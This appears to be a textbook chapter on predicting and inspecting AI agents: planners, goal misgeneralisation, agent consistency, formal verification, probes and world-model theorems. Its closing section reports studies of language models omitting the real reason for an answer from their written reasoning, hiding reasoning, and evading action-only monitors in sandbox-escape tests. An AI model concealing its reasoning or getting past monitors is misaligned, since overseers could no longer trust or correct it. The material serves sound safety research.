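A goal-based program can choose a different action even when the program and the percept are the same. For example, if it searches for one second before acting, it may find a better plan on a faster computer. An observer can often predict the action by running a copy of the program instead of reasoning about it, but the copy must have the same stored state and model and do the same amount of searching.

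### One destination, 184,756 routes

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a district of ten blocks by ten, from the south-west corner to the north-east corner. Every shortest route covers ten blocks east and ten blocks north, in some order, so there are

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

shortest routes, and all of them end at the same corner. An observer who knows the goal can name the destination and the distance, but not the first turn. If every route is equally likely, the chance of guessing the whole route is 1 in 184,756.

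Less specific predictions are more likely to be right. The robot has a 34% chance of passing through the central junction, and an 82% chance of passing through that junction or one of the two nearest ones it could reach in the same number of blocks. If the program always goes east when east and north are equally good, someone who knows this can predict all 20 moves.

Unequal travel times remove the ties, but the route can still be hard to predict because a small delay can change every move. Suppose the fastest route follows the southern and eastern edges of the district and takes 20 minutes, while the next fastest follows the western and northern edges and takes one second longer. A two-second delay at a single junction on the first route makes the robot switch to the second. It then goes north wherever it would have gone east, and east wherever it would have gone north, so all 20 moves are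 different, even though it arrives only one second later than it would have without the delay.

This holds for any planner that finds the lowest-cost plan. If no plan's cost changes by more than ε, the lowest cost can't change by more than ε either, even if the plan that achieves it is completely different. However, the outcome is stable only in what the cost measures. If the northern route passes a school and the cost ignores schools, a two-second delay elsewhere will send the robot past the school.

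Fixed rules can also produce sudden changes in behaviour. MCAS did nothing just below its angle-of-attack threshold and moved the stabiliser just above it, but an engineer could read that threshold in the rule. The delay at which the delivery robot changes its route isn't written down anywhere. It depends on the combined costs of many streets, so an engineer has to run the search to find it.

### Predicting an agent from its goal

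The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of how people predict things from their goals. His paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, an observer calculates what the hardware will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, the observer traces the program's instructions, assuming that the machine works as designed. From the intentional stance, the observer works out the best move given the machine's goals and its information about the game, and predicts that the machine will make it.

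Only the physical stance can predict a breakdown, but using it on a working computer would take an impractical amount of calculation. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. An opponent's best hope was to treat the machine like an intelligent human player.

Predictions based on an agent's goals work best when they leave out detail. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) points out that nobody can predict a stock trader's exact orders this way, but an observer may be very confident that the trader won't buy shares in utilities today. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, so the observer can ignore the rest.

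Daniel Dennett gives the example of a woman whose husband phones to say he will be home within the hour with his boss. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop outside the house and that two people will get out with a bottle. A physicist who could track every particle but knew nothing of people's goals would have to calculate each turn and each use of the brakes to make the same prediction.

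Dennett called predictions of this kind "very precarious" and listed several ways they go wrong. The observer may be mistaken about what information the agent has. Someone who assumed that Schiaparelli had a correct altitude, for example, would have expected it to keep its parachute. Several actions may be equally good, as with the 184,756 routes. The observer may also be worse at the task than the agent. A beginner can't work out a strong chess program's next move but can safely predict who will win.

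The agent's design may also be flawed. An observer who knew only that a dung beetle needs a sealed nest would wrongly expect it to fetch another ball after losing the first. The design stance usually works better for a simple reflex agent, because the rules remain a guide to its behavior even when they no longer serve their purpose.

### Motion that shows its goal

People who work beside a robot often have to infer its goal from its motion, such as what its arm is reaching for. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that designers had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

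Their model assumes that observers expect robots to move efficiently. Each path has a cost C, and its predictability is scored as exp(−C), so the cheapest path to the goal is the most predictable. For legibility, suppose the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q. The observer gives each possible goal G the probability

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − C\*(Q→G)) / exp(−C\*(S→G)),

where P(G) is the goal's probability before the robot moves and C\* is the cost of the cheapest path between two points. A goal becomes more likely if the path so far would be an efficient way to begin moving towards it. The legibility of a whole path is the average probability of the true goal along the way, with earlier moments counting for more.

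For example, suppose two cups stand 60 centimetres apart, and a robot's hand starts one metre back from the midpoint between them. The cost is the path length in decimetres, and both cups are equally likely to be the goal at first. The robot's actual goal is the right-hand cup.

| Path | Length | Probability of the right-hand cup when the hand is halfway forward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the cup | 104 cm | 82% |
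| Diagonally until it is level with the cup, then straight forward | 108 cm | 94% |

The longer path makes the goal clearer by moving away from the other cup early. It is also less predictable, because someone who already knew the goal would expect the straight line. The exact percentages depend on the unit of cost, which determines how efficient the observer expects the robot to be. In experiments by Dragan and colleagues, people's judgements supported the model and its prediction that clarity and predictability can conflict.

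A robot can exaggerate its motion too much. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far a robot's path could depart from the one people expected. In tests with people who had no experience of the robot, exaggerated paths within the limit made its goal significantly easier to read. Paths beyond the limit confused people and made them significantly less confident about what the robot intended.

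The formula can only divide probability among the goals the observer has thought of. If the robot is reaching for a spoon between the cups, the observer will still conclude it wants one of the cups.

### CoinRun: the wrong goal

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which the agent learned to do reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still competently reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

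This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent's skills carry over to new situations, but it uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. Someone who had watched the training would naturally have said that the agent wanted the coin. That description would have predicted its behaviour well during training, but so would "it moves right", and watching more levels of the same kind could not have shown which was correct.

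A third possibility was that the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this with levels whose end wall the agent could walk through. It reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time. Training had also produced a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come, and its estimate was highest just before the wall. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimate would have expected the agent to stop there. Inferring goals from an agent's internals therefore requires knowing which part controls its actions.

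The CoinRun agent was a feedforward network, which maps the current image to an action and stores nothing between images. It was structurally a simple reflex agent, so "move right" was an observer's description of its behavior, not a goal a designer had written into a planner. This shows that the intentional stance can be useful for an agent of any design, but can also mislead.

Agents learned other wrong goals in other games. An agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

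Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that simply fails. They calculated whether an agent's path was more likely to come from a program pursuing some goal or from one pursuing none. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and it requires a list of possible goals.

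More varied training can solve the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the agent could then find coins throughout the level. But in a maze where the reward was always near one corner, the agent kept relying on location until the researchers let the reward appear in quite a large area around that corner. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained only on levels with the coin at the end, then learned to pursue the coin by continuing to learn on new levels, where it received no information about rewards.

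These remedies are easier to apply when the designer already suspects which two goals the agent might confuse. In 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training methods that automatically search for situations that reveal the confusion. If only one training level in a thousand separates the coin from the end of the level, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most a thousandth of its possible average reward, and training may never correct the error. The researchers proved that the error cannot persist in this way if training instead minimises the agent's largest regret on any level. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. In their experiments, methods based on regret were more resistant to this error than training on randomly varied levels, though they did not always find the ideal policy.

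An observer who knows an agent's goal may still fail to predict how the agent will pursue it. In 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported AI agents that pursued their tasks in ways their operators had not expected.

### Does a language-model agent repeat itself?

A language model normally picks each token partly at random. Operators of some models can set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable token, but this doesn't guarantee identical runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, and a busy server may add them in a different order, so the totals differ slightly. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything after it may change too, as with the delivery robot's two routes. If each action has a 99% chance of matching the previous run when all the earlier actions matched,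 a sequence of 50 actions has a 61% chance of repeating exactly.

*Looking Forward* (2025) lists other causes of variation, including vague instructions, search engines that return different results, and updates to the model. An operator can remove some of these by writing clearer instructions or keeping the same version of the model, but can't remove the variation from a live search engine, which is part of the agent's environment.

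*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents vary in practice. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026, with the temperature set to zero where possible, and had each agent attempt every task five times. The tasks came from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service, and GAIA, which requires agents to browse the web, handle files and combine information from several sources.

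The outcome consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. The score is therefore higher when outcomes repeat, whether or not the agent succeeds.

Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the results for a model from April 2026, and its *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the results for one from March 2024.

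| | GPT-5.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Consistency in the mix of actions | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Consistency in the order of actions | 0.82 | 0.61 |

An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would score only about 0.5 or 0.6 for outcomes over a handful of runs. GPT-5.5 scored higher because its failures were concentrated on particular tasks, which an operator could identify by testing. Claude 3 Haiku failed about four times in five, but it too tended to fail on the same tasks each time.

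Predictability also depends on the kind of task. Princeton's *Agent* page on GPT-5.5 gives the model an overall consistency score, which also covers how much time and money it used, of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. The airline software in τ-bench offers few ways to change a booking, while a GAIA question about the world can lead to many different searches.

Across the models, agents repeated the mix of actions more consistently than their order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. This variation need not affect the outcome, since different sequences of actions can reach the same goal. But it makes auditing harder, because an inspector who has approved one sequence may see a different one next time.

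The wording of a request can also change the result. When Rabanser and colleagues rephrased instructions in the casual style of real users, with typos and abbreviations, most leading models did almost as well as before on τ-bench, but several did markedly worse on GAIA. Predicting what these agents will do may therefore require knowing the user's exact words as well as the task.

An agent's own estimate of whether it succeeded could help the observer. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after it had finished a task, how confident it was that its answer was correct. Recent models had become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at telling which answers were wrong. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 gave a higher confidence score to a successful run than to a failed one in 72% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Such scores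 help somewhat in deciding which results to check, but many failures still look like successes.

These results cover only two sets of tasks, with one supporting program for each, and developers have since released stronger models. An operator who watches an agent repeat one task also learns little about how it will handle a new one. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that an agent can behave consistently when it repeats a task yet have no common strategy across different tasks.

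### Many simple rules at once

Agents with fixed rules can also behave unexpectedly when they respond to one another. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's price, while the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the higher one reached $23.7 million before somebody stepped in.

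Anyone who knew either program's rule and the other seller's price could easily predict what that program would do. The result surprised people because nobody was looking at both rules together. Anyone who had multiplied the two numbers would have foreseen it, so the surprise came from missing information rather than any deep difficulty in predicting rules.

A stronger case is Langton's ant, an imaginary insect on an endless grid of white and black squares. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then changes the square's colour and moves one step forward. If all the squares are white at the start, the ant makes an irregular pattern for about 10,000 steps and then repeats the same 104 steps forever, building a straight diagonal road that neither rule describes.

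The ant follows fixed rules and its program stores nothing about the past, but its trail of coloured squares serves as a memory. Anahí Gajardo, Andrés Moreira and Eric Goles proved in 2002 that the ant can use this trail to carry out any computation, given a suitable starting pattern. So no method can answer every question about where the ant will eventually go, even for an observer who knows both rules and the colour of every square.

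In all these cases, the next action of a system with fixed rules is still easy to predict, and a computer can quickly simulate thousands of steps. The simulation is exact for the ant, but for a robot or a market it also requires a model of everything the rules act on, and errors in that model grow over time, as they do in a planner's forecasts. Fixed rules therefore have the greatest advantage in predictability over short periods and in surroundings the designer controls.

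Over longer periods, a known goal can be a better guide to behavior than known rules. An observer might not have been able to predict the exact prices set by a bookselling program that planned for profit. But if the program's model of its customers was even roughly right, it would not have priced a book about flies at $23.7 million.

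## What inspection and proof can show

An engineer who has an agent's program can read its rules, estimates or plans, and can sometimes prove that it will never take a certain action, even in situations nobody has tested. If the agent is a learned network, the engineer may first have to find out which design it has.

### What an inspector can read

| Design | Open to inspection | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
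| Simple reflex | The rules and their order | What the rules do in combination |
| Model-based reflex | The rules, the model and the stored estimate at each moment | Why the estimate changed |
| Goal-based | The goal, the model, the chosen plan and its predicted result | Why the program rejected other plans |

Suppose the fortieth rule in the reflex taxi's list is "if the road ahead is clear, speed up". The taxi carries out the first rule that fits, so an inspector can't tell when this one applies without checking that none of the 39 rules before it fits. A list of 100 rules contains 4,950 pairs, and any pair might conflict. Some effects depend on the world outside the program. MCAS's repeated activations depended on a faulty sensor and the pilots' corrections as well as its rule, so nobody could have foreseen them from the rule alone.

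An inspector can see from a stored estimate what the agent acted on, but not how the program computed it. In Tiger, a belief of 0.85 can result from one sound or three. If the agent also logs its percepts, the inspector can rerun the filter and find the step where the estimate went wrong. The Schiaparelli inquiry did much the same with the data the lander had sent.

Someone who reads the delivery robot's planned route before it sets out knows where it will turn, and can later compare the plan with the actual trip. But the plan doesn't show the 184,755 other shortest routes, and a full record of the search would be too long to read. Maria Fox, Derek Long and Daniele Magazzeni suggested in 2017 that people could get answers to narrower questions, such as why the robot didn't go past the station, by running the planner again with a requirement to pass the station and comparing the two plans.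 The comparison might show that the station route takes two minutes longer, which a person can check against a map. It covers only what the model includes, so schools can't be among the reasons for a route if the model leaves them out.

These records help only if the program acts on them. A designer could add a separate program that prints a plausible reason for every turn, but its output would not show how the taxi chose its route.

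### The Remote Agent

In May 1999 a goal-based program called the Remote Agent took control of NASA's spacecraft Deep Space 1. Its operators gave it goals for a given period instead of sending every command. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, an executive carried out the schedule by running many tasks at once, and a diagnosis program detected faults by comparing the spacecraft's behaviour with a model.

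Two years earlier, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had checked part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker. A model checker explores every state that a system can reach and reports any path that breaks a stated requirement. This is valuable for programs that run several tasks at once, because the result can depend on the order in which their steps happen, and tests try only some of the possible orders. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

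*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues rewrote about 3,000 lines of the executive's code as a 500-line model with only a few tasks, which took 12 person-weeks. They then checked two requirements: a task had to give up its claims on equipment before it ended, and the program had to stop a task if a condition the task relied on no longer held. Each check explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds. The group found five errors, four of which broke a requirement and one of which only wasted time. The program's developers thought they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

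One of the errors was in a monitoring process that slept when nothing had changed and woke up when something did:

```
1. The monitor checks for new events and finds none.
2. An event occurs and triggers a wake-up signal.
   The monitor is still awake, so the signal has no effect.
3. The monitor goes to sleep.
```

The monitor then sleeps through an event it should have handled. The fix is to make the check and the decision to sleep a single step that no other process can interrupt.

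The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on the morning of 17 May 1999. By seven o'clock the next morning, it had not switched off the ion engine as it should have. Two processes in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. The cause was the same gap between checking and sleeping, in a different part of the executive that programmers had written after the 1997 check ended. That check was also a trial of the method, and Havelund and colleagues had neither the job nor the resources to check the whole program.

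*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the deadlock never occurred in thousands of opportunities on the ground. Even 3,000 successful tests in a row would let an engineer be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, and only if conditions in flight match those in the test.

After the failure, Havelund and colleagues tried to find the error without being told where it was. Some read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, partly because they recognised the pattern from 1997. Others built a small model from those lines, and within a weekend the model checker had reproduced the deadlock. Meanwhile, the Remote Agent's team had found the cause and written a correction. The spacecraft's managers decided not to send it because nobody had tested it enough. They ran a new six-hour experiment with the old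 code instead, and the Remote Agent met its remaining objectives.

A reflex agent with two processes could have had the same error, so the deadlock doesn't count against planning itself. The planner was hard to test for other reasons. Engineers had varied its goals and starting conditions so that every pair of parameter values appeared in some test. But one kind of failure depended on three quantities: how long the engine took to start, how soon the next navigation pictures were due and how long the spacecraft needed to turn. Testing pairs could easily miss it. In most of the problems found late, the planner worked correctly but ran out of time before finding a plan. The engineers then worked out by hand when the form of the plan would change, and tested 88 starting times at, near and between those moments. They concluded that the planner would fail for about 0.5% of possible starting times.

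Even a visible search can be hard to interpret. During the flight, engineers saw the planner follow a path it had never taken on the ground, although conditions seemed nearly identical. The plan was correct. The engineers later discovered that the spacecraft's file of asteroids to photograph differed from the one used in testing, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

Every correction also made earlier evidence less relevant, because a test or proof applies to the version checked. Nayak and colleagues describe a review board that rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, and rejected them more often as the flight approached. The board sometimes chose to leave a known error in place and plan the experiment to avoid it.

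### Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, also relies on answers computed in advance. The table of answers takes up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. An engineer can look up any entry in the table, but a network produces its answers through thousands of multiplications, and nobody can tell by reading its numbers whether it will give bad advice in some situations.

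In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a way to prove properties of such networks and tried it on an early ACAS Xu prototype made up of 45 networks with 300 internal nodes each. Every node computes max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it either passes x on or returns zero. If we knew which of the two each node was doing, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems, could check it quickly. But 300 nodes have 2^300 possible combinations, a 91-digit number.

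A toy network shows how a proof works. It has one input x, two nodes and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. A verifier searches for a counterexample, an x in this range with y above 1. There are four cases, since each node can be on or off. If only h₁ is on, y equals x, and if only h₂ is on, y equals −x. Neither can exceed 1 in this range. If both are on or both are off, x must be 0, and so must y. No case gives a counterexample, so the claim holds for every x in the range, including the infinitely many values that testing would miss.

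Reluplex avoids going through most of the cases. It starts with values that may break the max(0, x) rule at some nodes, repairs them one at a time, and splits a node into its two cases only when repairs don't work. The problem is NP-complete, so some networks will always be slow to check, but many nodes turned out not to matter for a given question. Earlier tools built to check networks had handled only very small ones, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

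Katz and colleagues proved that the ACAS Xu networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do when it is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs would not change the advice.

Newer verifiers often avoid splitting by using linear bounds. In the toy network, when x is between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 1. In larger networks the bounds are usually too loose at first, so the verifier splits some nodes to tighten them.

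*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen such tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. The ACAS Xu networks are still among the test problems, but the largest network now has 138 million parameters. The questions about that network are narrow, such as whether slightly changing some of the pixels in a particular picture can change its label. For transformers, the type of network behind language models, the competition uses image classifiers with only two or three layers. These label about 60% of pictures correctly, and their designers kept them small because larger ones are hard to verify.

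A correct answer in the competition earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. It can be hard to decide which answers are correct, because many verifiers analyze the network as if its arithmetic were exact, while a computer that runs the network rounds the numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that an input very close to a boundary may count as a counterexample on one machine and not on another.

A proof about a network doesn't show that the aircraft will avoid a collision. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the early ACAS Xu networks together with a model of the aircraft's motion. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed the advice instantly and that the intruder flew in a straight line, and they still found cases that ended in a collision. A series of advisories could lead to a collision even if each one looked reasonable when the network gave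 it.

The proofs also don't cover whether the network's input is accurate. If the tracking software puts an intruder 20 kilometres away when it is really 500 metres away, the proof about distant aircraft guarantees that the network will report "clear of conflict". Similarly, an engineer could have proved that MCAS pushes the nose down whenever its conditions hold, and the proof would have been valid on both fatal flights.

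Proofs about known states may not carry over to an agent that acts on a belief about which state it is in. In the toy version of ACAS X with one step left, a verifier that checked each state separately could prove that the program gives an alert both from one level above the other aircraft and from one level below. Yet the program does nothing when its belief gives the two positions equal probability.

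### Finding plans inside a network

The engineers who worked on the Remote Agent and ACAS Xu knew which part planned and which part looked up answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's connections so that it earns more reward, sometimes without anyone knowing in advance whether the trained network will react, keep track of hidden facts or plan.

Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind studied this in 2019 using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull, so one careless push can make a level impossible. They trained a recurrent network with "model-free" reinforcement learning, giving it no model of the game and no search procedure. A network of this kind learned to solve about 99% of ordinary test levels. It solved more of the difficult levels when it had to wait a few steps before its first move, processing the same picture again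 at each step. The wait added no new information, so the improvement suggests that the extra computation helped the network choose its moves.

Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with a network of 1.29 million parameters. The network sometimes walked in circles, although every step carried a small penalty. It did so less often when it had been allowed to wait first, so it was probably circling to gain time.

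Researchers also looked inside the Sokoban network with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal values, which researchers train to predict some fact, such as where the agent will move later. If the probe is accurate, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the internal values so that the probe would predict a different move, then watch what the agent does. In the Sokoban network, the agent's later moves changed to match.

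In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square on the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The predictions formed a map of the agent's future moves. As the network processed a level, routes on the map grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, much as in a search that works from both ends at once. On levels with a short route and a long one, the researchers edited the network's internal values so that the map showed the long route, and the agent often took it. The plans emerged in training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from waiting.

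This network is closer to a goal-based agent, because it forms an internal forecast of its moves and the forecast affects what it does. From the outside it looks like a model-based reflex agent, since it updates a stored list of numbers with each percept and then outputs an action. A diagram of the network's layers would not have shown which type it was.

A probe can find only what a researcher has thought to look for. Choosing what to look for is fairly easy in Sokoban, because a plan is a set of moves on a visible grid, but nobody has a comparable list of targets for an agent that negotiates contracts. The studies show what the network usually does but prove nothing about levels the researchers didn't examine.

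### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can pursue a wide enough range of goals nearly as well as possible, an observer can work out how the agent's environment behaves from the agent's choices, without looking inside it.

Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a block with probability p, and an observer wants to estimate p without seeing any attempts. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left and then succeed in at most k of 50 attempts, or turn right and then succeed in more than k. The robot should choose whichever is more likely, so the direction it turns shows which that is. The observer repeats this with different values of k. If p is 0.5, the chances are as follows.

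| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 34% | 66% | Right |
| 24 | 44% | 56% | Right |
| 25 | 56% | 44% | Left |
| 26 | 66% | 34% | Left |

The robot switches from right to left at k = 25, and 25/50 gives the correct estimate of 0.5. This also works for an imperfect robot. If its chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible, it still has to turn right at k = 24, because the 44% chance from turning left is less than 90% of the 56% chance from turning right.

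The general theorem uses the same idea. Let δ be the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible, for any goal with up to n subgoals. The number n is called the goal's depth. The observer's estimate p̂ of any transition probability p then satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal with fifty attempts has depth 101 because it has one subgoal for the first turn and two for each attempt. For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.07. The estimate in the example was exact, but the bound is looser because it applies to every agent and environment that meet the conditions.

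Longer goals can make up for poor performance. With δ = 0.9, an agent may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of reaching its goal, and the bound on the error falls from 0.22 at depth 101 to 0.02 at depth 10,001. Rare events are harder to estimate. For p = 0.001, with δ = 0.1 and depth 101, the error can be nearly 0.005, or nearly five times the probability. A capable agent may therefore have a poor estimate of how likely a rare accident is.

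The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules don't change, that the agent sees the whole state and that it can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes permanent damage, such as a Sokoban box stuck in a corner. The agent must also respond to whatever goal it receives. Thermostats and the CoinRun agent don't take goals as input, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't show that Brooks's robots contained hidden models.

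Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents that optimize only for the next step. Such an agent must pick the best action, but it doesn't need to represent how likely that action is to succeed. If all actions had the same effects, for example, any choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were, so an observer would learn nothing about the probabilities from the agent's choice.

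The experiments used an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which each agent learned about from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals at a depth setting of 100, a simplified version of the method recovered the transition probabilities with an average error of 0.156 for agents given 500 steps and 0.032 for those given 10,000. It worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices alone. Because these agents already had explicit models and planned with them, it doesn't show that an agent trained without a model will develop one.

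Saying that an agent "contains" a world model can also mislead. The theorem is about the agent function, with the goal as an extra input, so an enormous table with the right entries would satisfy it as well as a planner would. The agent contains a world model in the sense that someone could calculate one from its answers, but the agent itself may never do that calculation or use the result to plan.

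*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose at random. The observer now needs to know how likely each first turn is, and δ has to be below one half. If δ were one half or more, the agent could toss a fair coin every time, which would reveal nothing, and still achieve at least half of the best possible chance of success. For p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 101, the guaranteed error rises from about 0.07 to 0.12.

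The theorem still holds if the agent sees only part of the state, or even nothing useful, because the goals refer to the true state and the agent has unlimited time. After its first turn, it can act at random and will eventually meet the conditions for every attempt without noticing. It only has to judge correctly which outcome is more likely. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if goals refer to what the agent observes, and might fail if slow success counted for less. Both conditions are normal for practical agents, so we can learn little about such agents from the extension.

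Cifuentes also found that it is enough to ask whether the agent would rather bet on a run of successes or a run of failures. These questions are simpler than the original goals, which combine a huge number of alternatives. For example, there are more than 600 trillion ways to succeed at most 25 times in 50 attempts. Suppose a perfect agent prefers seven successes in a row to a single failure, and a single failure to eight successes in a row. Then p⁷ ≥ 1 − p ≥ p⁸, so p is between about 0.797 and 0.812.

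An inspector could use such questions to look for mistakes in an agent's model. If the agent plans well by its own model but the model is wrong, the same method recovers that model, including its errors. For example, if a route planner's model contained a bridge that does not exist, its choices would reveal the error. In practice, it is hard to confirm that an agent meets the theorem's conditions. The best possible chance of reaching a goal depends on the probabilities that the observer is trying to find, and an agent that has learned the wrong goal may ignore the question.

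### Written reasoning

Many language-model agents write out reasoning before they act, and an inspector can read it without training a probe or asking about bets. This reasoning resembles a goal-based agent's plan but is less closely tied to the action. STRIPS's plan was the list of actions that Shakey carried out, whereas a language model's written reasoning is only one influence on its next action and may leave out the main reason for it.

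Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions and looking at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows why a sensible-looking explanation isn't enough. As with probes, researchers have to change something and see whether the action changes too.

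Written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. The model then has to write down its intermediate results to use them, which makes them difficult to hide. This advantage is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

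*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, November 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing out their steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Written reasoning may therefore become less informative as models improve, even if no developer trains them to conceal anything.

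Watching only an agent's actions is not an adequate substitute for reading its reasoning. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past a monitor that could see their actions but not their reasoning more often than earlier ones did. The institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace reasoning that people can read.
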